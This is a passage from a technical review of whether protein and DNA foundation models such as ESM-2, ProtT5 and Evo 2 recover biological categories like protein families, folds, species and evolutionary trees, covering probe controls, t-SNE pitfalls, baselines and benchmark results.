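where $\binom{n-1}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n-1$, and is zero if $k$ is larger than $n-1$. Ten objects have 1,024 possible labellings. A straight line in two dimensions can separate 92 of them. In four dimensions a flat boundary can separate 512, exactly half, and in nine dimensions it can separate all of them.

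Barring accidental alignments, a flat boundary can perfectly separate $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions under any division into two groups when $n$ is at most $d+1$. Goodfire's study had about 2,400 species and 4,096 dimensions, so such a boundary would exist even if the species were assigned to groups by tossing a coin. In such cases, only scores on examples left out of the probe's training are informative.

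Holding out test examples at random may not be enough, because they may closely resemble the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with control labels. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that predicted which of 45 parts of speech each word was. For the control labels, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever it occurred. A probe could do well on these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

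A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. The flexible probe would have looked slightly better on accuracy alone, though memorising words could account for nearly all of its score on the real labels. An even simpler linear probe scored only 64.0% on the random labels and almost as well as the original on the real ones.

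The same thing could happen with DNA if researchers split fragments at random into training and test sets, because both sets would then contain fragments from the same species. A probe could identify an organism's phylum (a very broad group) by recognising its species and recalling that species' phylum, even if the embeddings didn't group species by phylum. Researchers could test for this by giving each species a random phylum and retraining the probe, which would still score well if it were memorising species.

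Low selectivity in a control-label test is a reason to doubt a probe's score, but it doesn't prove that the probe alone produced that score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a readout that scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the model's representation can carry the information needed for the control, such as the identity of the word.

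Shuffling labels only within groups tests whether a probe's score comes from differences between the groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed internal states of language models at different positions in a chain of reasoning. Success was more common at early positions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position left only this shortcut for a probe to use. Probes using the original labels scored about 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For single cells, the equivalent is to shuffle cell-type labels within each laboratory. A probe that scores just as well with the shuffled labels is probably relying on differences between laboratories.

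### Two-dimensional maps

Many papers present a recovery as a map of the embeddings, with a colour for each known category. The maps are made with t-SNE or UMAP, which draw high-dimensional data on a plane. They are useful for exploring data but are weak evidence of a recovery.

For each object $i$, t-SNE turns distances into the probability that object $j$ is its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

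Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between objects $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ sets the width of the neighbourhood around object $i$. The program then moves points on the plane until the neighbour probabilities calculated from their positions resemble the originals.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this formula by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose objects in the same cluster are 1 apart and objects in different clusters are 10 apart, which gives a silhouette of 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 100.005 and 100.499 and lowers the silhouette to about 0.005, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues did this to a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The altered data had hardly any separation, but its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original map.

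This trick preserves the order of each object's neighbours, so it undermines a map as evidence of how far apart groups are, but not necessarily as evidence of which objects are neighbours. Bergam and colleagues also prove, however, that when distances are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can produce a completely different map. This matters for embeddings because distances in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equal. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) gives the example of random points on a high-dimensional sphere.

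The proofs don't carry over directly to UMAP, but UMAP is closely related to t-SNE. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work in which changing one t-SNE setting produces a range of maps that includes UMAP's. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chari and Pachter that found severe distortion in both t-SNE and UMAP maps of single-cell data.

Colouring the points by category can also mislead readers. If neurons occupy the left half of a continuous cloud and muscle cells the right half, colouring them red and blue makes the single cloud look like two groups. The reader is then using the labels to draw the boundary, much as a probe does, but without a score or a test set. A fairer test would be to ask someone to outline the groups before seeing the colours.

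### The controls a recovery needs

A simple baseline shows whether the category was already easy to find in the raw data. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, compared thirteen single-cell models with principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On stomach cells of 20 types, PCA reached an ARI of 0.65, and only one model did better, at 0.68. The recovery therefore can't be credited to something that only a large model could learn. This doesn't count against the cell types, and a category that even PCA can find is arguably especially likely to be real.

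A model has to be compared with a strong baseline. MMseqs2, a program that searches for related proteins by comparing their sequences, ranked a member of the right family first for 38.5% of queries in Ofer and colleagues' benchmark at its default settings, and for 65.6% at high sensitivity. A model that scored 50% would beat MMseqs2 only at the default settings.

Running the same network with random weights shows how much of the match comes from the input data and the network's design rather than from training. That share can be large. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model and 84% on one with random weights. In *InterPLM*, an autoencoder applied to ESM-2 with shuffled weights still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, but none that matched the biological annotations. This is good evidence that the annotation matches found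 with the trained model depended on training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored autoencoder features by how well another language model could describe them in words. Features from trained networks and from networks with random weights often scored about the same, although the latter tended to respond to only one or a few tokens (words or parts of words).

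The autoencoder also needs to be compared with a random version. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs they tested found only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore summarise a model's activity well without finding the categories behind it.

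Researchers use shuffled labels to rule out chance and the probe's own capacity as explanations for a good score. Shuffling the labels completely tests whether the readout could score as well on noise. Giving every sample from the same species or donor the same random label tests whether the readout could score as well by memorising groups.

Researchers train the readout on some families, donors or laboratories and test it on others, so that it cannot succeed by recognising close relatives or familiar equipment. They have to choose the held-out groups at the right level. For example, a test for phylum should leave out whole families but keep other members of every phylum in the training set.

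The model's own training data may also overlap with the test. Hou and colleagues included six datasets published after October 2025, by which time all the models they compared had been trained or published. The problem is harder with proteins, because two proteins can share a fold but have very different sequences. Ofer and colleagues removed training sequences that were too similar to some of their test sets, but ran no test that excluded whole folds. They acknowledge that their structural results therefore apply to folds covered by the training data, and don't show that the model would recognise a new one.

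## Proteins: families and folds

Proteins have several reference classifications, which do not always agree. Pfam groups proteins by sequence, while SCOP and CATH depend heavily on three-dimensional structure. A model trained only on sequences could match one classification well and another badly.

### How Pfam, SCOP and CATH sort proteins

All three databases sort domains instead of whole proteins, because one protein can contain several domains with different histories. Schütze, Heinzinger and colleagues (2022) write in *Nearest neighbor search on embeddings rapidly identifies distant protein relations* that up to 80% of proteins have more than one domain.

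Pfam groups proteins into families using their sequences, not their structures. Each family starts from a set of related sequences, lined up so that corresponding amino acids share a column. Software turns this alignment into a profile, a statistical summary of which amino acids tend to occur at each position, and then searches for other sequences that fit the profile.

SCOP and CATH start from experimentally determined protein structures. In SCOP, human experts make most of the decisions. CATH is more automated. Programs align the three-dimensional shapes of domains, then use profiles to assign proteins of unknown structure to the resulting groups. CATH is named after its main levels: class, architecture, topology and homologous superfamily ("homologous" means descended from a common ancestor).

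Csaba, Birzele and Zimmer (2009), in *Systematic comparison of SCOP and CATH*, checked how often CATH also groups together two domains that SCOP groups together. The table counts each pair only at the narrowest SCOP level that the two domains share.

| SCOP level | What its members have in common | Matching CATH level | Pairs on which CATH agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Sequence or function indicates a common ancestor | Homologous superfamily | 98% |
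| Superfamily | Sequences differ, but structure and often function suggest a common ancestor | Homologous superfamily | 92% |
| Fold | The same main helices and strands, arranged and connected in the same way | Topology | 82% |
| Class | A similar mix of helices and strands | Class | 81% |

These figures understate the disagreement, because the databases often draw domain boundaries in different places. SCOP tends to define larger domains, which CATH may split into several. Of the 27,553 proteins in both databases, only about 70% had domain boundaries similar enough for Csaba and colleagues to compare their classifications.

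Much of the disagreement about folds is about ancestry. Among pairs that SCOP places in the same fold but in different superfamilies, CATH places 12% in the same homologous superfamily, which implies a common ancestor not implied by SCOP's classification. CATH places another 6% in different topologies. A few very common folds account for many of the conflicts, but plenty involve other folds. In one example, two domains have similar shapes but different numbers of helices. SCOP assigns them to different folds, while CATH classifies them as relatives.

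A model that reproduced CATH perfectly would therefore appear to make mistakes when scored against SCOP. Csaba and colleagues found this effect with TM-align, a program that compares protein structures. TM-align made far fewer apparent errors when they tested it only on pairs that both databases classify the same way.

Researchers seldom explain their choice of reference. *The value of protein structure classification information*, a survey of the scientific literature, found 44 articles that cited both databases but used only one, almost always without giving a reason. Of these, 35 used SCOP. In 14 of those 35, researchers were training or testing an algorithm and used ready-made sets of dissimilar SCOP domains, so convenience may have played a part.

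The definitions also affect how surprising a match would be. A Pfam family is a set of sequences that fit a statistical pattern, and a protein model learns statistical patterns from sequences, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. SCOP families also rest partly on sequence similarity. Superfamilies are a harder test because their members' sequences may show little resemblance, and folds shared by unrelated proteins are harder still.

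### Early claims and distant relatives

*Biological Structure and Function Emerge from Scaling Unsupervised Learning* (Rives, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of the ESM (Evolutionary Scale Modeling) protein models, trained on about 250 million sequences. According to the 2021 journal version, linear projections of the embeddings can identify information about a protein's helices and strands and its overall three-dimensional shape, but this is not evidence that proteins with the same fold lie close together in the embedding space.

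Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues (2020), in *ProtTrans*, trained six types of language model on up to 393 billion amino acids. They drew t-SNE maps of 14,323 proteins from SCOPe, an extended version of SCOP, and concluded that the embeddings captured "some biophysical features" of proteins. The wording was appropriately modest, given the weaknesses of such maps. Their numerical results came from further networks trained with labels, which correctly classified 81–87% of amino acids as part of a helix, a strand or neither, and distinguished membrane proteins from water-soluble ones 91% of the time.

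At least some of what such models encode comes from training. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights in the *InterPLM* control described earlier, the matches with biological annotations disappeared.

Schütze and colleagues tested whether distances between embeddings reveal family relationships without further training. They used 14,433 CATH domains, no two of which shared 20% or more identical amino acids over most of their length. For each of 10,874 queries, they checked whether the nearest other domain belonged to the same homologous superfamily. With embeddings from ProtT5, one of the *ProtTrans* models, it did 70.9% of the time. The rate was 40.3% for the sequence search program MMseqs2 at high sensitivity and 4.0% for a comparison of the proportions of the twenty amino acids.

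This is some of the best evidence that a protein model recovers more than obvious sequence similarity, because CATH relies on structures to establish many of these relationships and the model was given none. MMseqs2 and ProtT5 also found partly different relatives. Using MMseqs2 for its confident matches and ProtT5 for the rest raised the score to 73.0%, and always choosing correctly between the two would have raised it to 78.2%.

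However, recovery varied greatly between models. ESM-1b, a later ESM model, scored 68.5%, but ProtBert, which also comes from *ProtTrans* and was also trained to fill in hidden amino acids, scored only 21.0%. CPCProt did no better than the amino-acid proportions. Training on protein sequences is therefore not enough to make members of a superfamily appear as neighbours. The weaker models may lack the information, or they may encode it in a way that barely affects distances.

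The test also used single domains. In practice, researchers often have a full-length protein, and the usual embedding of a protein is the average of the embeddings of its amino acids:

$$\bar e=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i$$

Here $L$ is the number of amino acids and $e_i$ is the embedding of the amino acid at position $i$. If a protein has three domains, the average blends all three, so the protein's nearest neighbour may be one with a similar blend instead of one that shares a particular domain.

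When Schütze and colleagues searched 313,518 full-length proteins for shared Pfam families, MMseqs2 ranked 52% of the correct proteins above the first incorrect one, compared with 37% for ProtT5. Each method found about two-thirds of the correct proteins in its first 300 results, so ProtT5's main problem was ranking them. Some of ProtT5's apparent errors may have been real relatives that Pfam had not yet annotated.

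Biologists can annotate a protein by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Ofer and colleagues tested this on 219 CATH domains from the "midnight zone", where related sequences have diverged so far that standard alignment should not detect the relationship. Each query received the label of the closest of 69,605 other domains. The smallest ESM-2 model in the study, with 35 million parameters, gave the right homologous superfamily for 40.7% of the queries. The alignment tool MMseqs2 was still right for 34.7%, and with a margin of error of about 8 points the difference is inconclusive. An ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters reached only 42.7%.

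In an earlier study by Heinzinger and colleagues, ProtT5 reached 64% on the same queries, well above MMseqs2. But profile search, which compares each query with a statistical summary of a whole family, reached 77%. Embeddings can therefore find relatives that pairwise sequence comparison misses, but so can sequence statistics gathered across a family.

### Why families can be present but hard to see

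*ProtSent*, by Ofer and colleagues, also examined how the whole embedding space relates to the SCOPe hierarchy. It used SCOPe-40, the set of 2,207 domains in 917 families mentioned earlier, and began with averaged embeddings from the 35-million-parameter version of ESM-2, without further training.

Clustering these embeddings gave an NMI of 0.823 but an ARI of only 0.054, which is close to chance. Small families inflate the NMI. There are 514 families with only one domain each, and the other 403 families contain 1,693 domains in total. The silhouette was −0.143, so domains tended to be closer to some other family than to their own.

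Distances between domains in the embedding space also did not follow SCOPe's hierarchy. Domains that shared a class and fold but not a superfamily were further apart, on average, than domains that shared only a class. If the space were organised by SCOPe's categories, domains would be closer together the more levels they shared.

Yet the same embeddings contain family information. Of the 1,693 domains with a family member in the set, 49.9% had one as their nearest neighbour. This is compatible with the low ARI, since retrieval needs only one relative nearby. The alignment program phmmer achieved 75.3% at its most sensitive settings.

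One reason for the poor clustering is that the embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between two random domains was 0.85, and most of the variation lay in the equivalent of about 8 of the 480 dimensions. Those few directions strongly affect the distances between domains, even if what they encode has little to do with families.

Ofer and colleagues tested this explanation by whitening the embeddings, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening uses no labels and is reversible, so it can't add information about folds. In the earlier example with two laboratories, it would undo the tenfold stretching that hid the class. The team assigned 3,244 test proteins to folds by a vote of their three nearest labelled neighbours. Whitening raised accuracy from 58.4% to 68.0%, nearly as high as with a linear probe.

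The same study can be used to compare the information a model contains with what can be recovered from the distances between its representations. The lower half of the table gives results after the further training described below.

| Model | Nearest neighbour in the right family | Fold accuracy, three nearest neighbours | Fold accuracy, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 35 million | 49.9% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
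| ESM-2, 150 million | 55.4% | 51.9% | 75.0% |
| ESM-C, 300 million | 37.1% | 35.5% | 70.0% |
| ESM-2, 35 million, after further training | 68.5% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| ESM-2, 150 million, after further training | 74.3% | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| ESM-C, 300 million, after further training | 79.7% | 68.1% | 75.3% |

Before further training, ESM-C, a more recent protein model, did slightly better than the smallest ESM-2 with a linear probe but much worse with nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour gap mostly reflects how ESM-C arranges folds in its embedding space, rather than how much it has learned about them.

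Averaging also hides information. Ofer and colleagues also compared proteins one amino acid at a time, matching each amino acid in one protein with the most similar one in the other. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when all members of a family rank near the top. For the 150-million version of ESM-2, the score rose from 0.424 with averaged embeddings to 0.606, almost equal to phmmer's 0.607. The model was not trained further, so its output for individual amino acids already contained the family information missing from the averages.

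### Training a model to group relatives

Ofer and colleagues trained the models further with a contrastive loss to make families easier to find. They used pairs of related proteins instead of two altered views of one object. The pairs came from the same Pfam family, the same cluster of predicted structures, or a database of proteins that physically interact. For ESM-C, they also added measurements of how mutations affect proteins.

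The adjusted Rand index (ARI) of the smallest model rose from 0.054 to 0.507, and the average distance between two domains now decreased with each additional SCOPe level they shared. The silhouette score increased only to 0.053, so the families were still barely separated. Retrieval gains were no larger for domains that closely resembled the training sequences, which counts against simple memorisation.

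The result after this training does not count as recovery in the sense used here. The training targets included Pfam families, which describe many of the same relationships as SCOPe labels, although they did not include the SCOPe labels themselves. The clusters of predicted structures also add information close to what SCOPe's curators use. These clusters mattered most in tests on an earlier version of the method, where removing them cut the improvement in fold recognition from 40.5% to 15.3%, while removing Pfam left the improvement about the same. Each figure comes from a single training run.

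Further training also made the smallest model worse on ten of the 17 tasks where Ofer and colleagues could compare linear probes. It improved on one and stayed about the same on six. The largest drop was in predicting the effects of mutations in a viral protein, where the correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell from 0.56 to 0.25. Fold recognition did not get worse. These losses may have occurred because a model that learns to place related proteins together also learns to disregard differences between them, just as image models learn to disregard whatever the researchers' alterations change. Ofer and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results on mutations.

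Protein families are therefore one of several patterns in the original embeddings, and they are not the main influence on the distances between proteins. Researchers can make families clearer by using labelled relationships, and partly by whitening the embeddings or comparing them in finer detail, but someone who clustered the averaged embeddings without already knowing about families would probably not discover them.

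### Stored patterns or an understanding of folding

A model could recognise related proteins because it has learned how amino acid chains fold, or because it has stored statistical patterns left by their shared evolution. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) investigated how ESM-2 predicts contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch when a protein folds.

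Positions that touch in a folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. If a mutation makes one amino acid larger, a second mutation that makes its neighbour smaller may restore the fit. A program can detect this coevolution by comparing many related sequences. ESM-2 makes each prediction from a single sequence, but it was trained on many related ones and could have stored their statistics.

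Zhang and colleagues first looked at shortened versions of proteins, each missing part of a normal domain. One version of human myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two helices. Without them, water-repelling amino acids that are normally buried would be exposed, so the remainder probably can't keep its usual shape. ESMFold, a structure predictor that uses ESM-2, nevertheless gave it nearly the same shape as the matching part of the complete protein. AlphaFold2, which compares related sequences directly, made the same mistake. Similar errors occurred across a set of 18 shortened proteins. One would expect such errors from programs that reproduce a familiar structure instead of predicting how the given chain would fold.

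Earlier research also found that ESM-2 performs better on proteins with many similar sequences in the training data. A model that had learned the physics of folding should depend much less on the number of such sequences.

To examine the stored statistics, Zhang and colleagues replaced each amino acid in a protein with every possible alternative and recorded how the model's predictions changed at all positions. The result is a table of numbers

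$$J_{i,a,j,b}$$

each giving the change in the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$ when position $i$ contains amino acid $a$. A protein of 100 amino acids gives 100 × 20 × 100 × 20 = 4 million such numbers. The team summarised them as one strength for each pair of positions and treated the strongest pairs as predicted contacts.

Across 1,431 proteins, an average of 80% of ESM-2's top predicted contacts between distant parts of the sequence were correct. A simpler statistical model, fitted separately to each protein's relatives, reached 67%, and a predictor trained on known contacts reached 87%. ESM-2's individual scores also correlated with those from the simpler model, and the correlation strengthened with model size before levelling off. This suggests that ESM-2 has learned much the same coevolution that biologists extract from protein families.

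Zhang and colleagues then asked whether ESM-2 stores these statistics by family or in smaller pieces. They hid all of a protein except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded structure, then gradually revealed more of the sequence. Revealing amino acids next to the segments was about two and a half to three times as effective as revealing the same number at random, whereas amino acids from anywhere in the protein should have helped if the model first had to identify the family.

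The change was often abrupt. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 missed the contact between two distant helices when given 13 additional amino acids beside each helix, but recovered it completely when given 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up pairs of motifs (short, recurring stretches of sequence) along with the distance between them. Different protein families can share such pairs.

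This experiment tested contacts, not family membership, so it is only indirect evidence about families. But stored motifs could explain much of the family information in the embeddings, because related proteins inherit motifs from a common ancestor. A Pfam profile also identifies related proteins by patterns at particular positions. A model could recover families this way without representing how proteins fold, and the families would still be real, since shared motifs are evidence of common descent.

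Motifs should be less useful for recognising folds that unrelated proteins evolved separately. The distances in the untuned ESM-2 are consistent with this, since domains that shared a fold but not a superfamily were no closer together than domains with different folds. The higher scores for fold recognition are only weak evidence to the contrary, because just 718 of the 3,244 test proteins came from the part of the benchmark designed to test fold-level recognition. SCOP's divisions also complicate the comparison, because some of the supposedly unrelated proteins are related according to CATH.

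A model that correctly recognises related proteins may still not represent how they are related. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that learning which amino acids are likely in a given context is different from inferring the evolutionary relationships among a set of sequences.

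## Genomes: species and the tree of life

A bacterial genome is thousands of times longer than a typical protein, and some of its statistical patterns run through its whole length. A DNA model therefore has far more evidence of ancestry to work with than a protein model. Evo 2 is the best-known test case. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, March 2026) reports that the model's internal features correspond to several known structures, including the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes and stretches of viral DNA in bacterial genomes.

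The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB) bases its tree on 120 marker genes. These genes are about 1,000 letters each, so together they make up about 3% of a four-million-letter genome. Random samples of a genome therefore contain little of the DNA used to build the tree. If a model's embeddings of such samples still match the tree, traces of ancestry must extend well beyond the marker genes.

### Evolutionary distance inside Evo 2

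Goodfire gave each species one embedding, averaged over random stretches of its genome. The angle between two species' embeddings tended to grow with evolutionary distance, but not in proportion to it. Adding up the angles along the shortest path through neighbouring embeddings made the relationship closer to linear. This relationship did not hold for the most distant pairs, nearly all of which included a member of the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

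Goodfire also looked for a simpler arrangement in which distances between species could be measured directly, without going through neighbours. The team reduced the 4,096 numbers in each embedding to 10, using a projection fitted so that the angles between species would match their distances on the tree. The correlation between the angles and the tree distances reached 0.98. However, the projection has 40,960 adjustable weights and the tree was its training target, so a high score on the species used for fitting is not very surprising.

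In a harder test, Goodfire left out about 20 clades at a time (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants), which together contained a fifth of the species. The correlation on the missing clades was about 0.9. This is a better guide to what the embeddings contain than the result from leaving out species without regard to clade. In that test, the projection did as well on the left-out species as on the training species, presumably because it had already been fitted to their close relatives.

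The ten fitted directions account for about 70% of the variation among the species embeddings, whereas protein families had little influence on distances in ESM-2. But Goodfire's averaging favours this result, because it cancels most of what is particular to one gene or region and keeps what the whole genome has in common.

Goodfire fitted the projection to the tree, so 0.98 and 0.9 are scores for a supervised readout. The shortest-path result is closer to a recovery because labels were used only to choose the layer. The lineage tags in Evo 2's second phase of training may also have contributed to these results. Tagged collections made up about 80% of that phase, according to the sampling weights in Arc Institute's *OpenGenome2*, a description of the training data. The tags affect the finished model. NVIDIA (2025), which offers Evo 2 as an online service, tells users they can insert a tag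 to push the generated DNA towards a chosen organism.

An informal replication found the same pattern, but much weaker. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-day project from ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. The project followed Goodfire's published procedure, using 2,458 bacterial species and a single graphics processor.

| Comparison with distances on the tree | Goodfire | Replication |
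|---|---|---|
| Direct angle (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Fitted 10-dimensional projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The write-up lists the choice of species as a suspected cause. The species came from three portions of Evo 2's training data and may have covered the tree of life unevenly. The write-up also mentions five samples per genome. If those were five regions of 4,000 letters each, they would cover about 0.5% of a typical genome instead of Goodfire's 5%, and the averages would be much noisier.

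The write-up also wrongly gives 0.98 as Goodfire's score on held-out clades. Both 0.98 and 0.504 come from species used in the fitting, so the two figures are more comparable than the write-up suggests, and the gap between them is harder to explain. A flexible projection fitted directly to the tree should have scored higher than 0.504 if the embeddings were as informative as Goodfire's. Until someone repeats the work on Goodfire's list of species, the evidence that Evo 2's distances follow ancestry is stronger than the evidence that they follow it closely.

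### Why letter composition follows ancestry

Goodfire also trained a standard machine-learning program to predict each species' position in the 10-dimensional space from genome-wide statistics on strings of up to four letters. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual positions. There are only 340 such strings (4 + 16 + 64 + 256), so a short table of counts contains most of what the fitted projection extracts from Evo 2.

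These counts follow ancestry because relatives inherit the processes that shape them. Take the share of a genome that consists of the letters G and C. Mutations keep changing letters, and a cell's repair machinery corrects some changes more reliably than others. Suppose a G or C turns into an A or T at rate $u$, and the reverse happens at rate $v$. If $g$ is the share of G and C, it stops changing when losses equal gains:

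$$g\,u=(1-g)\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{v}{u+v}$$

The share settles at 50% if gains and losses are equally frequent, and at 33% if losses are twice as frequent as gains. When one species splits into two, both start with the same composition and nearly the same repair machinery, so their compositions drift apart slowly. Natural selection also affects composition. For example, fast-growing bacteria benefit from codons that let them use their genes quickly, and related species often share a way of life.

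A short stretch of DNA is enough to detect such patterns. If letters were independent, the share of G and C in a stretch of 2,000 would typically be within about one percentage point of the whole genome's share, which ranges across bacteria from under 25% to over 70%. Real letters are not independent, but Goodfire averaged over many such stretches, so the sampling error should still be small.

### Whether composition makes the recovery trivial

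A sceptic could argue that Evo 2 has recovered nothing about evolution. Goodfire's random sampling does not stop the model from matching genomes by composition. Similar DNA produces similar embeddings, and related bacteria have similar DNA, which might be enough to explain the result. If evolution only replaced single letters, counting the differences between two genomes would give distances that tracked the evolutionary tree, without any model.

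This objection counts more against the claim that Evo 2 represents evolutionary history as such than against the claim that the model found something real. Composition resembles a natural latent, since two separate stretches of a genome each reveal it. Goodfire compares it to an author's style and suggests that Evo 2 infers the species from the DNA it has already read, then adjusts its predictions. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) cites work by Breslow and colleagues which found that the model can learn from examples in its input without further training, so it is at least capable of this.

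Composition therefore explains the recovery without making it false, but it makes the result less impressive as an achievement of a large model. The study lacks the baseline that would show how much less impressive. That baseline would build the same network of neighbours and fit the same kind of projection, using the 340 string counts in place of Evo 2's embeddings. If the counts also reached a correlation of about 0.9 on held-out clades, there would be no reason to think that Evo 2 had added anything. Goodfire's correlation of 0.9 doesn't settle this, because the 19% of the variation it leaves unexplained could be noise or further information about ancestry.

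Another test would use unrelated bacteria with similar composition, such as separate lineages whose genomes have shrunk and become rich in A and T. A model that tracked only composition would put them close together. If Evo 2 kept them as far apart as they are on the tree, it would have to be using more than composition.

### Sorting DNA fragments by counting strings

When microbiologists sequence everything in a sample of seawater or soil, they get a mixture of DNA fragments from many species and have to work out which fragments come from the same species. *Revisiting K-mer Profile for Effective and Scalable Genome Representation Learning* (Çelikkanat, Masegosa and Nielsen, 2024) describes each fragment by its counts of the 256 possible four-letter strings. Clustering these counts recovered species better than clustering embeddings from two DNA models, HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2.

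The win over HyenaDNA means little because its developers trained it only on the human genome. DNABERT-2 is a fairer comparison because its training covered many species. These tests were done before Evo 2 existed, so they don't show that counting strings would match Evo 2.

Çelikkanat and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network on the counts using contrastive learning without species labels, treating the two halves of each fragment as matching views. The method relies on the fact that two halves of a fragment always come from the same genome, while two random fragments from a large collection seldom do.

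On samples that imitated marine communities, the network recovered 120 and 134 species with an F1 above 0.9, more than DNABERT-S, a version of DNABERT-2 trained further to separate species. On plant-associated and artificial samples, the two models performed about equally well. A category that such a simple network can find is probably a strong pattern in the data. But sorting by species doesn't require a large model, so a large model's success at it is poor evidence that the model has learned anything deep about species.

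### Matching distances is easier than rebuilding a tree

A tree gives the order in which lineages split, but distances between species can be nearly correct and still imply the wrong order. Suppose A and B are sister species, as are C and D. The branch leading to each species has length 1, and a branch of length 0.05 connects the two pairs. The distance is then 2.00 within each pair and 2.05 between members of different pairs.

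The standard way to recover the branching is to divide the four species into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and add the distances within the pairs. The correct division has the smallest total. Here, pairing A with B and C with D gives 4.00, while the other two divisions each give 4.10. If a model underestimates the distances from A to C and from B to D by 3%, their total falls to 3.98 and the method wrongly identifies A and C as sister species. Errors of 3% would hardly lower a correlation calculated over thousands of bacteria.

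*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether these models could rebuild evolutionary trees. The team embedded each protein sequence, measured the distances between embeddings and built trees from those distances using neighbour joining, a classical method. They used 1,533 published trees from the TreeBase database and 9,586 gene-family trees from TreeFam.

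Every internal branch of a tree divides its tips into two groups. The team's error score, the normalized Robinson–Foulds distance, is based on counting these divisions:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\text{divisions found in only one of the two trees}}{\text{all divisions in both trees}}$$

It is 0 if the trees branch in the same way and 1 if they share no divisions. The simple baseline was the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ.

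The table also shows how well clusters of bacterial proteins matched species in GTDB. Homogeneity is the share of uncertainty about species that knowing the cluster removes. It is 1 when each cluster contains only one species.

| Method | Tree error, TreeBase | Tree error, TreeFam | Species homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and tree-building programs | 0.65 | 0.32 | – |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |
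| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Phyla, masked prediction only | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Phyla, trained to place relatives | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

All eight existing models in the study did worse than Hamming distance on TreeBase. Six of them beat it on TreeFam, so the paper's general statement that existing models fail to outperform this baseline is too strong. Evo 2 did worse than Hamming distance on both collections.

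Phyla, the team's own model, has only 24 million parameters and reads many sequences together, so it can compare them directly. The team trained it to produce distances that pick the correct pairing under the four-species rule described above. The training targets came from counting matching positions in aligned sequences, so Phyla's success isn't a recovery in the sense used here.

Phyla improved on the best existing model by 0.04 on TreeBase and 0.09 on TreeFam. Classical programs, which align the sequences and then infer a tree, were well ahead of both. Measured from the best existing model, Phyla closed about a third of the gap on TreeBase and a quarter on TreeFam, less than the roughly half that Ektefaie and colleagues report. Phyla's practical advantage is speed. It needed less than an hour for TreeFam on a single graphics processor, while the classical programs needed about 66 hours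 on several computers.

The version of Phyla trained only on masked prediction is more relevant to recovery because it had no training on evolutionary relationships. It was worse than Hamming distance at rebuilding trees, but its clusters matched species almost as well as the full model's. A self-supervised model can therefore group sequences by species without representing how the species branched. The match may be weaker than the homogeneity score suggests, because homogeneity doesn't penalise splitting one species among many clusters.

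### Whole genomes and single genes

Goodfire's result is compatible with Evo 2's failure on gene trees. Goodfire averaged over many thousands of letters per species, which brings out genome-wide composition. A single protein has only a few hundred amino acids, and its sequence doesn't show which codons encoded them, though codon choice is part of a genome's style. Evo 2 is also a DNA model, so a benchmark made of proteins may be a poor measure of what it can do with genes.

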